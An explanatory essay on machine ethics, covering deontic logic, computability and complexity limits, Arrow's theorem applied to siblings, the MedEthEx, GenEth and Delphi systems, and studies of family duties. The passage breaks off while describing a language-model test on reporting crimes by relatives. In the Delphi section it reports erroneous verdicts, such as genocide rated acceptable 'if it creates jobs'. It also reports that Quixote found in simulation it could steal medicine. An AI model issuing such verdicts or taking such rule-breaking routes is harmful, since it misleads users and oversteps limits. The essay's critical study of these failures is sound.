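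Programmers can encode duties before logicians agree on a logic for them. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) uses answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and constraints and a solver searches for sets of conclusions that satisfy them. It treats norms as constraints that other considerations can override, which avoids Chisholm's contradiction. Whichever logic the programmer picks, someone still has to decide which ways of failing a mother are worse.

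### Who owes what to whom

Let c stand for "the mother gets good care". Oc is true if she ought to get it, but the formula doesn't specify who has to provide the care or whom that person would wrong by failing. Logicians can add the agent with an operator called stit, short for "sees to it that". "It ought to be that the daughter sees to it that c" specifies the daughter as the agent, but it doesn't distinguish a duty she owes her mother from one she owes her late father because she promised him she would look after her mother.

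The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld supplied the missing distinction in 1913. He thought lawyers used the word "right" for several things, and he sorted these into pairs. One pair is a claim and its matching duty, which *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) describes as a single bond seen from either side. *The Order of Physical Law* (2025) gives the example of a landowner whose right that B stay off the land implies B's duty not to enter. Without that right, B has no such duty, and Hohfeld called B's position a privilege. He also identified powers to change somebody's claims and duties, such as the mother's power to release her daughter.

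*The Order of Physical Law* treats obligation in deontic logic as equivalent to Hohfeld's duty. This works only if it does not matter whom the duty is owed to. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) argues that an operator faithful to Hohfeld needs two subscripts, one for the person who has the obligation and one for its source or beneficiary. If the obligation goes unmet, that other person has been wronged or should receive compensation.

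The formula O[d,m]c can be used to mean that the daughter owes it to her mother to provide the care. The daughter has a privilege against her mother to do q when she does not owe it to her mother to refrain from q, written ¬O[d,m]¬q. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026), which builds on work by Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl, describes privilege as a directed version of ordinary permission. The direction matters because the daughter may have a privilege against her brothers to turn the spare room into an office and still wrong her mother by doing it.

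Directed operators also make conflicts easier to record. Suppose the daughter has promised the spare room to both her mother and her son. If r means "the mother gets the room", her obligations are O[d,m]r and O[d,s]¬r. These do not produce a contradiction if axiom D applies only within each pair of people. The program can report that she will wrong one of them and owe that person an apology, but it cannot work out which promise she should break.

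Even two subscripts have to be defined carefully, as the promise to the father shows. The father is the source of the duty and the mother is its beneficiary. If a programmer uses one subscript for either role, the program may send the apology to the wrong person.

Some claims are against everyone rather than a particular person. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) formalises Alan Gewirth's moral theory in Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs. It defines a person's right to something as an obligation that nobody interfere with it. This definition fits the sand castle builder's claim against everybody on the beach better than it fits a mother's claim on her daughter. Isabelle found a model that satisfies all the axioms, which shows that they are consistent, but the model contains only one individual and so includes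 no case of one person owing something to another.

### A case that no program can always decide

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a robot guarding an engineer with a criminal past. She has written software to control railway points, and she hands over all the code. The robot should keep her in custody if the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. There is one right answer, the robot has all the information, and nothing happens by chance, but Englert and colleagues prove that no program can always find the right answer.

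The proof depends on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this in every case. Suppose a program A could. Someone could then use A to write a program A′ that takes any program as input, runs forever if that program stops when given its own code, and stops if it doesn't. Given its own code, A′ would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so A cannot exist.

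For any program B and any input y, one can write railway control software that works as follows. Given an input n characters long, it simulates the first n steps of B on y. If B stops within those steps, the software sends the train towards the workers. Otherwise it ends safely. The software always finishes quickly, and some input makes it dangerous exactly when B eventually stops on y. A robot that could always tell safe software from dangerous software could therefore solve the halting problem.

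The robot could test the software on longer and longer inputs. It would eventually identify any guilty engineer, but it would never finish checking harmless software, so an innocent engineer would stay in custody forever.

The result is sound, but it has little moral content. The rule for when to release her is already settled, and the difficulty is in establishing a fact about software. A son who promised to install his mother's alarm only if its code was faultless could face the same problem, but most family duties do not depend on how an arbitrary program behaves on infinitely many inputs. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the hard cases may be rare and artificial, and add that even defining a typical case of the halting problem is difficult. They make no claim about whether a human guard would do better.

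In practice, a regulator can avoid much of the problem by requiring the manufacturer to supply a proof of safety that a computer can check, and they recommend a version of this approach. The robot would then only have to check the proof, although it would reject some harmless software whose author could not supply one.

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) draws a larger conclusion from the same mathematics. It compares the halting problem in importance to Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", because a machine cannot determine in advance whether it will find a solution or search forever. But Turing proved only that no single test works for all programs, and many particular programs can be proved to stop. A programmer can make any program stop by adding a time limit and a default answer. Choosing the default, such as releasing the engineer after two days, is a moral decision that somebody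 has to make beforehand.

### Too many plans to compare

Many problems are solvable in principle but would take too long to solve. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Stenseke surveys the problems that arise from ethical theories and finds that most are not tractable.

For a consequentialist, choosing the best of n separate acts is easy, even with a different score for each value. Choosing the best combination is much harder, because two helpful acts can be harmful together. A day centre and a new carer might each suit the mother but exhaust her if they start in the same week. There are 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations of n acts, which is more than a billion when n is 30. At a billion combinations a second, a computer would need 13 days for 50 acts and about 37 years for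 60. (Stenseke gives the last figure as 37 billion years, which seems to be a slip.) If order also matters, the number of plans grows roughly as n!, the product of all whole numbers up to n. But four acts have only 15 combinations, or 64 ordered plans, which a person could go through in an afternoon.

These counts are for a program with an oracle that reveals how good each plan's outcome would be. Without one, the program has to work out probabilities from evidence. Programs often do this with a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which events affect the chances of others. Computing exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists for such problems.

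Even approximating these probabilities is NP-hard. Approximation becomes fast under some restrictions, for example if no probability in the network is very close to zero, but Stenseke points out that real situations are not guaranteed to meet them.

Deontic logics have similar problems. Stenseke cites a proof that no program can decide, for every formula in a fragment of stit logic, whether it is satisfiable. Decidability depends heavily on the details of the logic, since *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* proves that its own version is decidable. Guido Governatori and colleagues have a tractable deontic logic, but it can express obligations and permissions only about simple facts and their negations.

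Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That is probably right if "perfect" means optimal in every possible case, but it has little bearing on whether a machine could advise one family well. The count of 2ⁿ − 1 rests on the assumption that the value of one plan reveals nothing about the value of another. In practice, a plan with three afternoons at the day centre is usually about as good as one with four, and a program can skip whole groups of bad plans. Learning from examples is also theoretically hard in general, yet Stenseke notes that deep learning often works well for reasons nobody can fully explain.

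People also have limited time and memory. Stenseke proposes that a moral theory meant to guide action should require agents to solve only problems they can feasibly solve. If act utilitarianism requires a calculation that would take longer than the mother has left to live, that may be a reason to revise it as a guide for both her daughter and her daughter's chatbot.

### How many people, and how far ahead

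A reasoner with limited resources has to leave something out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, model this as a choice between breadth and depth. Breadth, b, is the number of people or groups the reasoner distinguishes plus the number of connections between them. Depth, H, is how many steps ahead the reasoner follows the consequences. They assume that the total cost is αb + βbHᵖ, where α and β are positive and p is at least 1, and that this cannot exceed a budget B. It follows that

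H ≤ (B/(βb) − α/β)^(1/p).

When the budget is large, the greatest possible depth shrinks roughly in proportion to b^(−1/p).

Suppose a program considers the daughter, her mother and the two teenagers. There are four people and, if every pair is connected, six connections, so b is 10. Adding her two brothers and two neighbours makes eight people and 28 connections, so b is 36. If p is 1, a program that could look 36 months ahead for the smaller group could look only about 10 months ahead for the larger one.

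Saving computation by looking fewer steps ahead or by grouping people together can lead to the wrong act. Kanwal and colleagues imagine a small online network of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can sanction only the extremists or the connector as well. Over two steps, the broader sanction scores better, at −0.088 against −0.297. Over ten, resentment builds up and the broader sanction scores worse, at −0.715 against −0.581. But a moderator who groups the connector with the extremists cannot choose the narrower sanction, however far ahead she looks.

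The trade-off between breadth and depth follows from the assumed formula for how much computation is needed, which leaves out the worst-case difficulty of searching through plans. Some such trade-off is still plausible for both people and machines. Kanwal and colleagues then treat ethical theories as strategies for different limits on computation. They describe utilitarianism as a strategy of breadth, contractualism as one of depth, and care ethics as one that concentrates on close relationships, though they call these sketches caricatures.

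The framework makes family loyalty look like a way of saving effort. On this account, a daughter concentrates on her mother because she cannot think about everyone, so with more computing power she should presumably consider more people. But if her mother has a claim on her, more computing power does not weaken it, and the model, like any weighted sum of welfare, cannot represent such a claim.

Kanwal and colleagues may be right, though, that people with the same values can disagree because they economise on thinking in different ways. One of the daughter's brothers might be thinking about next winter and the other about the next ten years. A person or program would then have to combine their views.

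### When the siblings vote in a circle

Suppose the daughter and her two brothers agree to settle the matter by majority vote. They rank the options like this:

| Sibling | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | Mother moves in with her | Carers in mother's flat | Nursing home |
| Elder brother | Carers in mother's flat | Nursing home | Mother moves in with daughter |
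| Younger brother | Nursing home | Mother moves in with daughter | Carers in mother's flat |

The daughter and the younger brother prefer moving in over carers. The daughter and the elder brother prefer carers over the nursing home. Both brothers prefer the nursing home over moving in. Every option loses to another by two votes to one, although each sibling's ranking is consistent.

A program could hold a vote between two options and then put the winner against the third, but the option it held back would always win, so whoever set the order of the votes would in effect make the decision. If the first vote is between carers and the mother moving in with her daughter, the family ends up with the nursing home. If it is between carers and the nursing home, the mother moves in with her daughter.

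The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. His theorem covers any finite group of at least two people, who may rank three or more options in any order. Arrow considered rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. He required that the group prefer one option to another whenever everyone in it does, and that the group's ranking of any two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. He proved that only a dictatorship meets both conditions, meaning that the group always follows one person's strict preferences, whatever everyone else thinks.

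So a machine that combines people's rankings cannot meet every condition. It could award two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last. This gives the siblings a three-way tie, and in other cases it violates the condition about pairs. Suppose five relatives all rank the nursing home last. Three put moving in first and carers second, and the other two put carers first and moving in second. Moving in wins by 8 points to 7. If those two then rank the nursing home second and moving in last, carers win by 7 points to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about moving in versus carers.

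A program could avoid the theorem in several ways. For example, it could ask people for scores and average them, since scores carry more information than rankings. But averaging requires the assumption that the elder brother's seven out of ten means the same as his sister's. The theorem also does not directly cover systems like Delphi, which pool verdicts on single acts.

Cycles may also be uncommon. Three people can rank three options in 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. Cycles disappear if everyone places the options along one scale, such as how much of the care comes from outside the family, and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The younger brother breaks this pattern by putting the middle option, carers, last, perhaps because he doesn't trust strangers alone in the flat with his mother. If he came to trust them enough to prefer carers to moving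 in, carers would beat both other options.

Arrow's theorem applies to families, parliaments and committees of ethicists as much as to machines, so it gives no reason to prefer a human procedure for combining rankings. But the siblings can also talk, and one of them may change their mind. They can also ask their mother, who may still be able to release her daughter from the duty, which the brothers cannot do by outvoting their sister.

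## Research systems built to give moral verdicts

Around 2001 the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson asked her husband Michael, a computer scientist, whether there was a way to rank competing moral obligations. Keats's *Designing a Moral Machine* reports that Michael was then reading about the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer tries to murder the crew, and thought machines with such abilities might be close. The couple have worked on the problem ever since. Their programs learn a short, explicit principle from a few cases that ethicists have judged. Delphi, which another group released in 2021, learned instead from more than a million judgments by crowd workers, and nobody can directly read the rule it follows.

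### Four patients and a principle

The Andersons started with Bentham's act utilitarianism, expecting a machine to do the arithmetic more carefully than people do and without favouring itself. But act utilitarianism can require sacrificing one person for the greater good, and it ignores what people deserve for what they have done. So the Andersons turned to Ross's prima facie duties.

Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, object to W. D. Ross's reliance on intuition when duties conflict. People may have no intuition about a case, or conflicting ones, and they tend to emphasise whichever duty excuses what they wanted to do anyway. The Andersons borrow a method that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951: generalise from judgments about particular cases, test the generalisation on further cases, and revise it until it agrees with the judgments about them.

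In their test dilemma, a competent adult refuses a treatment, and the doctor has to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties matter: respecting the patient's autonomy, not causing or allowing harm, and promoting the patient's welfare. Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a strong violation to +2 for strong satisfaction, with 0 if the duty isn't involved.

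In one case a man refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. He understands the consequences, and the complications he risks are not likely to be severe. The Andersons score the case like this:

| Duty | Accept the refusal | Try again |
|---|---|---|
| Respect autonomy | +2 | −1 |
| Prevent harm | −1 | +1 |
| Promote welfare | −1 | +1 |

Adding up the columns gives 0 for accepting the man's decision and +1 for trying again, yet the Andersons say medical ethicists would accept it. Addition therefore gives the wrong answer, so the program has to learn how the duties combine.

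With these duties and scores, there are 18 possible profiles for the dilemma. The Andersons gave their program the correct answer for four of them, and swapping the two actions in each produced four examples of a wrong answer. The program then used inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that covers all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. Under the rule it found, a doctor should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to prevent harm or severely violate the duty to promote welfare. This rule gave the correct answer for the other 14 profiles.

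Those correct answers came from a 1989 discussion of similar cases by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, which the Andersons believe reflects a consensus among bioethicists. The program recovered a pattern in judgments that two experts had already made, and 18 profiles are few enough for a person to go through by hand. But the Andersons think nobody had stated the rule before. The rule is also short enough for a doctor to read and dispute, which is an advantage over a trained network.

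The Andersons built the rule into MedEthEx, an adviser for health workers. The user answers questions about a case, and the program converts the answers into scores and returns a verdict with a justification. The Andersons also used the rule in EthEl, a system that reminds old people to take their medicine, and later in Nao, a small humanoid robot. A physician enters how much harm a missed dose could do, how quickly, and how much good the medicine should do. The scores change as the hours pass, until the rule favours a reminder or an e-mail to the physician.

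Scientific American's wording of the robot's rule, which may be only a loose summary, leaves out the condition about full autonomy. Taken literally, that wording would have the robot challenge the man who refused the antibiotic, whereas the doctor's version would have it leave him alone.

### Building up the list of duties

Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe GenEth, a program that starts without the fixed list of duties and fixed scale used in MedEthEx. An ethicist enters a case, names its morally relevant features, rates how much each action involves them, and marks the better action. GenEth infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature, then compares actions by the differences between their scores.

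One of their examples is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. Taking control and leaving the driver alone score the same for avoiding a collision and for staying in lane, but leaving the driver alone scores +1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, while taking control scores −1. The ethicist prefers leaving the driver alone, so the differences are (0, 0, 2). In the second case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The car should take control, so the differences are (0, 2, −2).

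GenEth begins with a principle so loose that every action counts as preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum difference required for each duty until the principle excludes all the wrong answers. If that also excludes a right answer, it adds an alternative clause to bring the answer back. After these two cases, one action is preferable to another if either of these holds:

- it scores at least 1 higher for staying in lane
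- it scores no more than 1 lower for staying in lane and no more than 1 lower for respecting autonomy

The Andersons then add the cases of a driver rushing a passenger to hospital and a driver who brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind. The resulting principle still has a clause that ranks one action above another if it scores at least 1 higher for staying in lane, regardless of anyone's safety. Read literally, this clause puts staying in lane above preventing the gravest injury. The principle can also rank two actions above each other if one is better at staying in lane and the other at avoiding a collision. An ethicist could correct both faults by entering more cases, but only after noticing them.

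GenEth has a good way to detect when its list of duties is too short. If two cases have identical scores but the ethicist gives them different verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then add a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale. For example, the neighbour's drives to hospital and the paid-off overdraft might score the same for gratitude until an ethicist added the giver's motive as a feature. Dancy would expect such additions to go on forever, but that is less worrying for a robot whose only task is to give out pills.

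The Andersons tested the principles against the judgments of five ethicists. Earlier researchers had suggested comparing a machine's conduct with that of ordinary people, but the Andersons considered this too low a standard. Each ethicist answered 28 multiple-choice questions about several kinds of dilemma, and 123 of their 140 answers, or about 88%, matched the system's. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, and some questions repeated cases from which the system had learned, so 88% is probably too high an estimate of how often the principles would match outside ethicists' judgments about new cases.

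### The gutters and the stranded friend

The Andersons illustrate conflicts between duties with an example. You promised your elderly parents that you would clear the overflowing gutters on their house today. As you are about to leave, a friend whose car has broken down some distance away rings to ask for a lift and reminds you that you owe her a favour. Keeping your promise is a duty of fidelity, repaying her is a duty of gratitude, and helping either of them is a duty of beneficence.

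The Andersons give no scores for this case and learned their principle from the medical one. The scores below and the rule applied to them are invented, but they show how such a program would work.

| Duty | Clear the gutters | Fetch the friend | Difference (fetch minus clear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Beneficence | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Gratitude | −1 | +1 | +2 |

Suppose the program has learned to recommend fetching the friend if either of these conditions holds, and clearing the gutters otherwise:

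- the difference is at least −2 for fidelity, at least 1 for beneficence and at least 2 for gratitude
- the difference for beneficence is at least 3

The first condition covers moderately serious promises, and the second covers emergencies, where it doesn't matter who owes whom a favour. With the scores in the table, the difference for beneficence is 0. Neither condition holds, so you should clear the gutters.

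Now suppose your friend has broken down beside a motorway after dark, so you raise the beneficence score for fetching her from +1 to +2. The difference becomes 1, which meets the first condition, and the program's verdict is that you should fetch her. If you then remember that water is coming through your parents' ceiling, you might raise the beneficence score for the gutters to +2 as well. The difference returns to 0, and the verdict changes back to the gutters.

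The program does the arithmetic correctly every time, but you supplied the scores. You had to decide whether a dark motorway deserves a 2, and whether you owe the favour for a borrowed drill or for a month of visits when you were ill. MedEthEx takes its scores from the user's answers, the robot from a physician's estimates, and GenEth from an ethicist. The Andersons wanted a principle partly because people rationalise, but someone who hates ladders can rationalise just as easily by giving the friend's trouble a 2.

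The scores also leave out whom you owe. You owe fidelity to your parents and gratitude to your friend, but the program has only one number for each duty. The problem is worse for beneficence, where a single number has to cover both your parents' house and your friend's safety. The obvious thing to do is to call your parents and ask whether the gutters can wait until tomorrow. If they say yes, they release you from today's promise and most of the conflict disappears. A program that compares only two actions can't suggest the call unless somebody has entered it as a third.

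The Andersons claim less for family cases than for robots. In their paper on GenEth, they say that people are more likely to agree about how machines should treat us than about how people should treat one another. Scientific American's article goes further and lists the human tendency to favour "those near and dear to us" among the reasons that people make poor ethical decisions. That is a sensible worry about a robot choosing which resident gets the television remote, but a strange objection to someone helping their own parents by clearing their gutters.

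### Delphi and its crowd

The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in October 2021 as a website where anyone could describe a situation and receive a moral verdict. Delphi called "helping a friend" good and "helping a friend spread fake news" bad. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save a child was okay, and that killing one to please a child was wrong.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, give two reasons for learning from examples instead of programming in moral principles. One is that the AI of the time could not apply abstract rules to complicated situations. The other is that society has not agreed on general moral principles, and they do not think scientists should choose them for everyone else. Like the Andersons, they appeal to Rawls's 1951 method, but they rely on crowd workers instead of ethicists.

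The Commonsense Norm Bank combines existing datasets into a collection of 1.7 million judgments. Most of these derive from a dataset whose situations came from an advice column, a collection of short stories and two Reddit forums, including one where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Crowd workers wrote rules of thumb for these situations, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5 a.m. Many entries concern family life, and typical phrases include "cutting contact with my parents" and "favour one child over the other".

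Delphi was built on a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Other researchers had trained the model further on common-sense questions. This was relevant because moral judgment often depends on ordinary facts, such as the danger of putting a coin in an electric socket. Jiang and colleagues then trained the model on the Norm Bank for about three days. It learned to classify each situation as good, bad or a matter of discretion, and to add a short comment.

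Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, report that Delphi answered 92.8% of 1,000 examples held back from training correctly. An answer counted as correct if at least two of three crowd workers rated it plausible. GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from 2020, got 60.2%, or 82.8% when its prompt included worked examples. GPT-4, from 2023, got 79.5% without examples. Delphi had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of material used in the test.

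Many of the test cases may also have been easy. On an automatic version of the measure, Delphi scored 86.9% when trained on a thousandth of the training examples and 93.2% when trained on all of them. One of the source datasets was designed to exclude divisive subjects such as mercy killing. A score of about 93% is therefore weak evidence of how Delphi would handle a daughter's question about a mother with dementia, since people who know all the facts can still disagree about that case.

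Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations with added details to test whether Delphi changed its verdict when people would. Its verdicts always moved in the same direction as the human judgments, and in 74.5% of cases the size of the change matched too. This is perhaps Delphi's best result, because simple lists of duties are not sensitive to such details.

### Where Delphi went wrong

Delphi's verdicts also changed with details that should make no difference. It rated practising the drums acceptable at 12:15 p.m. but rude at 12:30. It rated torturing a cat cruel if done "in secret" but okay "if others don't see it", and performing genocide okay "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues report these failures themselves and suggest that a harmless phrase that usually accompanies good actions can flip the verdict on a terrible one.

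Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi labeled spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children reasonable, spending $15,000 or $15 million okay, and spending $15 billion wasteful. After visitors shared many embarrassing answers, the website added a disclaimer, and then a set of conditions that users had to accept before asking a question.

Moral verdicts are also difficult when a duty to one's family conflicts with the law. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts that people might excuse, such as stealing money to feed one's hungry children. Keats reports that Mark Riedl's Quixote, which learned from crowd-sourced stories about going to the pharmacy, discovered in a simulation that it could steal medicine when the need was urgent and money was short. Whether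 that counts as moral insight or a fault is an open question that measuring accuracy cannot answer.

Delphi also reflects the limits of its crowd workers, who were mostly educated white Americans. It labelled eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean and offensive. Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi on sentences that combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the sentences overall, and about 6% of those describing people by wealth or social class. When "have" was changed to "*should* have", the overall figure fell to 0.2%, so some of the errors may come from treating a statement about rights as a description of how people are actually treated.

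Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies. For Delphi+, they paid people to correct the system's answers to about 78,000 questions from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities. This roughly halved the errors in the human rights test. Another version, Delphi Hybrid, divides a situation into parts, rephrases it and gets Delphi's verdict on each part. It also applies ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", then selects the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. Delphi's original verdict on "mass genocide for greater good" was neutral, and the hybrid's was negative. The hybrid did 3.7% better on deliberately difficult questions of this sort and 2.0% worse on ordinary ones.

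The hybrid is easier to inspect, but it gives up part of the original reason for using a crowd. Jiang and colleagues had not wanted scientists to choose everyone's moral principles, yet for the hybrid they chose Gert's. They acknowledge the need for principles and point out that Rawls himself later argued that principles of justice should correct common opinion. Choosing "do not kill" is hardly controversial, but it would be much harder to choose a rule about how much grown children owe their parents.

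### Whether Delphi describes or prescribes

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people judge to be right without claiming that they are correct. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, deny that such a system can be purely descriptive. They argue that the trained model at best reproduces the spread of opinion among the people who supplied the data, at the time they supplied it, which a researcher could learn about with a survey. But Delphi takes a new situation and outputs "it's wrong", and in their view a moral judgment is inherently a statement about how things ought to be.

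Talat and colleagues argue that this also undermines the diversity of the data, which Jiang and colleagues regard as a strength. A description of public opinion should include conflicting judgments, but a system that issues verdicts has to resolve them, and training tends to favour the more common view. Talat and colleagues compare this with a well-known contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average was very close. Somebody could check the ox's weight on a scale, but there is no comparable way to measure whether a moral judgment is right. Prejudice against Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe, so a model trained on judgments from those places could learn it as common sense.

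Talat and colleagues also object that nobody can argue with the result. Societies came to reject slavery because some people kept disagreeing openly with the prevailing view. A person who disagrees with a model's output has no one to debate or hold responsible, since the crowd workers never saw the new question and the researchers disclaim the answer. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy". They consider such models "unsafe at any accuracy", and would rather researchers build in particular safeguards, as car makers fit seat belts, than try to teach models ethics.

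In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that people can report moral opinions without endorsing them. They say Delphi's answers can be read like the results of the World Values Survey, which has published people's moral views by country since 1981 and is run by social scientists who don't intend to create norms. Concluding that everyone ought to follow the majority would take a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues neither give nor support. They accept that people might treat a system like Delphi as a moral authority, and they oppose using it for real decisions. The 2025 version repeats that Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide.

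The reply works better for the dataset than for the website. A survey shows how many people in which country gave each answer, so a reader can see the minority. Delphi's "it's rude" leaves out who thinks so and how many disagreed. The system also extends the crowd's opinions to situations nobody in the crowd considered. Jiang and colleagues could have avoided much of the criticism by displaying something like "about 70% of these American crowd workers would probably call this rude".

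Talat and colleagues overstate their case, though, when they say that providing a moral judgment is prescriptive regardless of context. A prediction with that kind of label would be a factual claim. It might still influence people, as the Norwegian care managers' expectations did, but a published survey could do the same without being a moral judgment.

### Asking what people could agree to

Some of the people who worked on Delphi have since proposed different approaches. Sydney Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from contractualism, the family of theories in which right and wrong depend on what the affected people could agree to under suitable conditions. Because negotiation among everyone affected is slow and expensive, they propose that an AI system approximate the likely agreement, with more effort when the case calls for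 it. In a routine case, it could follow an established rule, on the assumption that people would accept it. In an unusual case, it could work out what each person stands to gain or lose and look for terms they would all accept.

Bargaining suits the gutters example rather well. Your parents would probably agree to wait a day so that your friend could get home, especially if you promised to come first thing in the morning. The method considers each person separately instead of combining them as the duty scores do. Unlike the voting rules that Arrow's theorem covers, it can also account for how much each person cares about the outcome.

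But predicting that your parents would release you from a promise doesn't release you from it, and they could reasonably complain that you should have asked. If the program cannot ask, as with a mother whose dementia is advanced, its designers have to decide whether to go by the woman she is now or the one who said ten years ago that she never wanted to be a burden. They also have to decide what makes an agreement fair, since a daughter who has always given in to her brothers might accept terms she should refuse. The proposal is mainly an argument about how developers should design such systems, and it leaves these choices to them.

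### Listing the considerations

Another approach helps people reason about a moral problem instead of giving them a single verdict. The oldest example is SIROCCO, which Bruce McLaren described in 2003. Given a new problem in engineering ethics, SIROCCO retrieved relevant principles and past cases that a person could use to build an argument. McLaren thought ethical problems were too ill-defined for the program to draw the conclusion itself. SIROCCO found useful material but did less well than an ethics review board.

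In *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate 218,000 values, rights and duties that bear on 31,000 situations. Human annotators judged 91% of the generated items to be of good quality. Kaleido, a smaller model trained on this material, lists the values, rights and duties that bear on a situation and estimates how relevant each one is and whether it supports or opposes the action. Human raters preferred Kaleido's lists to GPT-4's.

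For the woman whose mother has dementia, such a list might include a duty to care for one's parents, her children's need for attention, her mother's safety and her own right to a career. That could help if she had been thinking only about guilt and money. But it wouldn't tell her which matters most, and raters' approval of a list doesn't show that it includes everything important. If the list begins with the duty to care for one's parents and ends with her own career, she may also mistake the order for a ranking and be swayed by it.

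## Tests of language models on duties to relatives, friends and neighbours

Delphi's builders tested it on almost every part of everyday morality. In more recent studies, researchers ask language models narrower questions and vary how close two people are to see whether the answer changes. Knowing how people answer similar questions helps in interpreting the results.

### How people judge someone who helps a stranger

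The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people should value strangers much as they value those close to them, and he gives away 40% of his income. But when his mother developed Alzheimer's disease, he spent more on her care than his arguments allowed. He said that "it is different when it's your mother". McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) begin *What We Owe to Family* with this story and ask how people would have judged him if he had kept giving the money to strangers.

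They wrote short stories about more ordinary kinds of help. In one, John notices a woman moving into a flat down the hall and helps her with her furniture. She is either a stranger or a cousin he hasn't seen or spoken to in years. In another version, the stranger and the cousin are both moving in, and John helps only one of them. In a third, he stays in his flat and plays video games. The table gives average ratings from 305 people, on scales from 1 to 9 where 5 is neutral. On the obligation scale, a high score means the character fulfilled an obligation and a low score means the character violated one.

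| What the person did | Goodness (stranger) | Goodness (relative) | Obligation (stranger) | Obligation (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped the only one in need | 7.73 | 7.63 | 6.52 | 6.89 |
| Helped one of two | 5.80 | 6.35 | 5.20 | 6.27 |
| Helped nobody | 4.80 | 4.28 | 4.88 | 4.30 |

When only one person needed help, participants thought about equally well of helpers whether they helped a relative or a stranger. When the helper had to choose between the two, participants thought better of someone who chose the relative, but still rated someone who chose the stranger on the positive side of neutral (5.80). They were harshest on people who simply neglected a relative.

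John has hardly any relationship with his cousin. Jane English based grown children's duties to their parents on a continuing, loving relationship. If her theory extended to cousins, John would owe his cousin little more than he owes any new neighbour. The ratings suggest that people mildly disagree with that conclusion.

Participants did not favour relatives in every situation. In another story, two students ask a professor called Debbie to meet them on their day off to talk about graduate school. One is a stranger and the other is her cousin's daughter. In stories like this one, participants thought better of someone who helped the stranger, and judged that she had better fulfilled her obligations. They seem to believe that some roles require impartiality, and that family ties should count for less in them.

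All the participants lived in the United States. McManus and colleagues mention the theory of morality as cooperation, which suggests that people widely regard family obligations as a moral matter. But the strength of these obligations may vary. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) cites Joan Miller and David Bersoff's 1992 work on conflicts between justice and responsibilities to other people. According to the paper, relationship, role and social position carry particular moral weight in parts of East and South Asia. It also cites Kush Varshney's proposal that developers take account of both universal principles and *viśeṣa-dharma*, a Sanskrit term for the duties of a particular person in a particular context.

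People also protect relatives who have done something wrong. McManus and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lee and Holyoak in which adults were less willing to report a brother than a stranger for a crime, even when the brother was clearly guilty.

### Reporting a crime by someone close

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* tests six language models on whether to report an offence when the offender may be someone close. Each prompt describes a person who witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary, at one of four levels of severity. In the mildest fraud, the offender adds $20 to a travel expense claim, and in the worst, he pads a department's budget by $20,000 with fabricated paperwork. The offender is a stranger to the witness, an acquaintance such as a neighbour, a friend, or a family member. Each prompt ends with one of three questions: whether it is right to report the offence,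 whether people report it, or "do you report it". There are 27 prompts for each combination of question, severity and closeness, or 1,296 in total.

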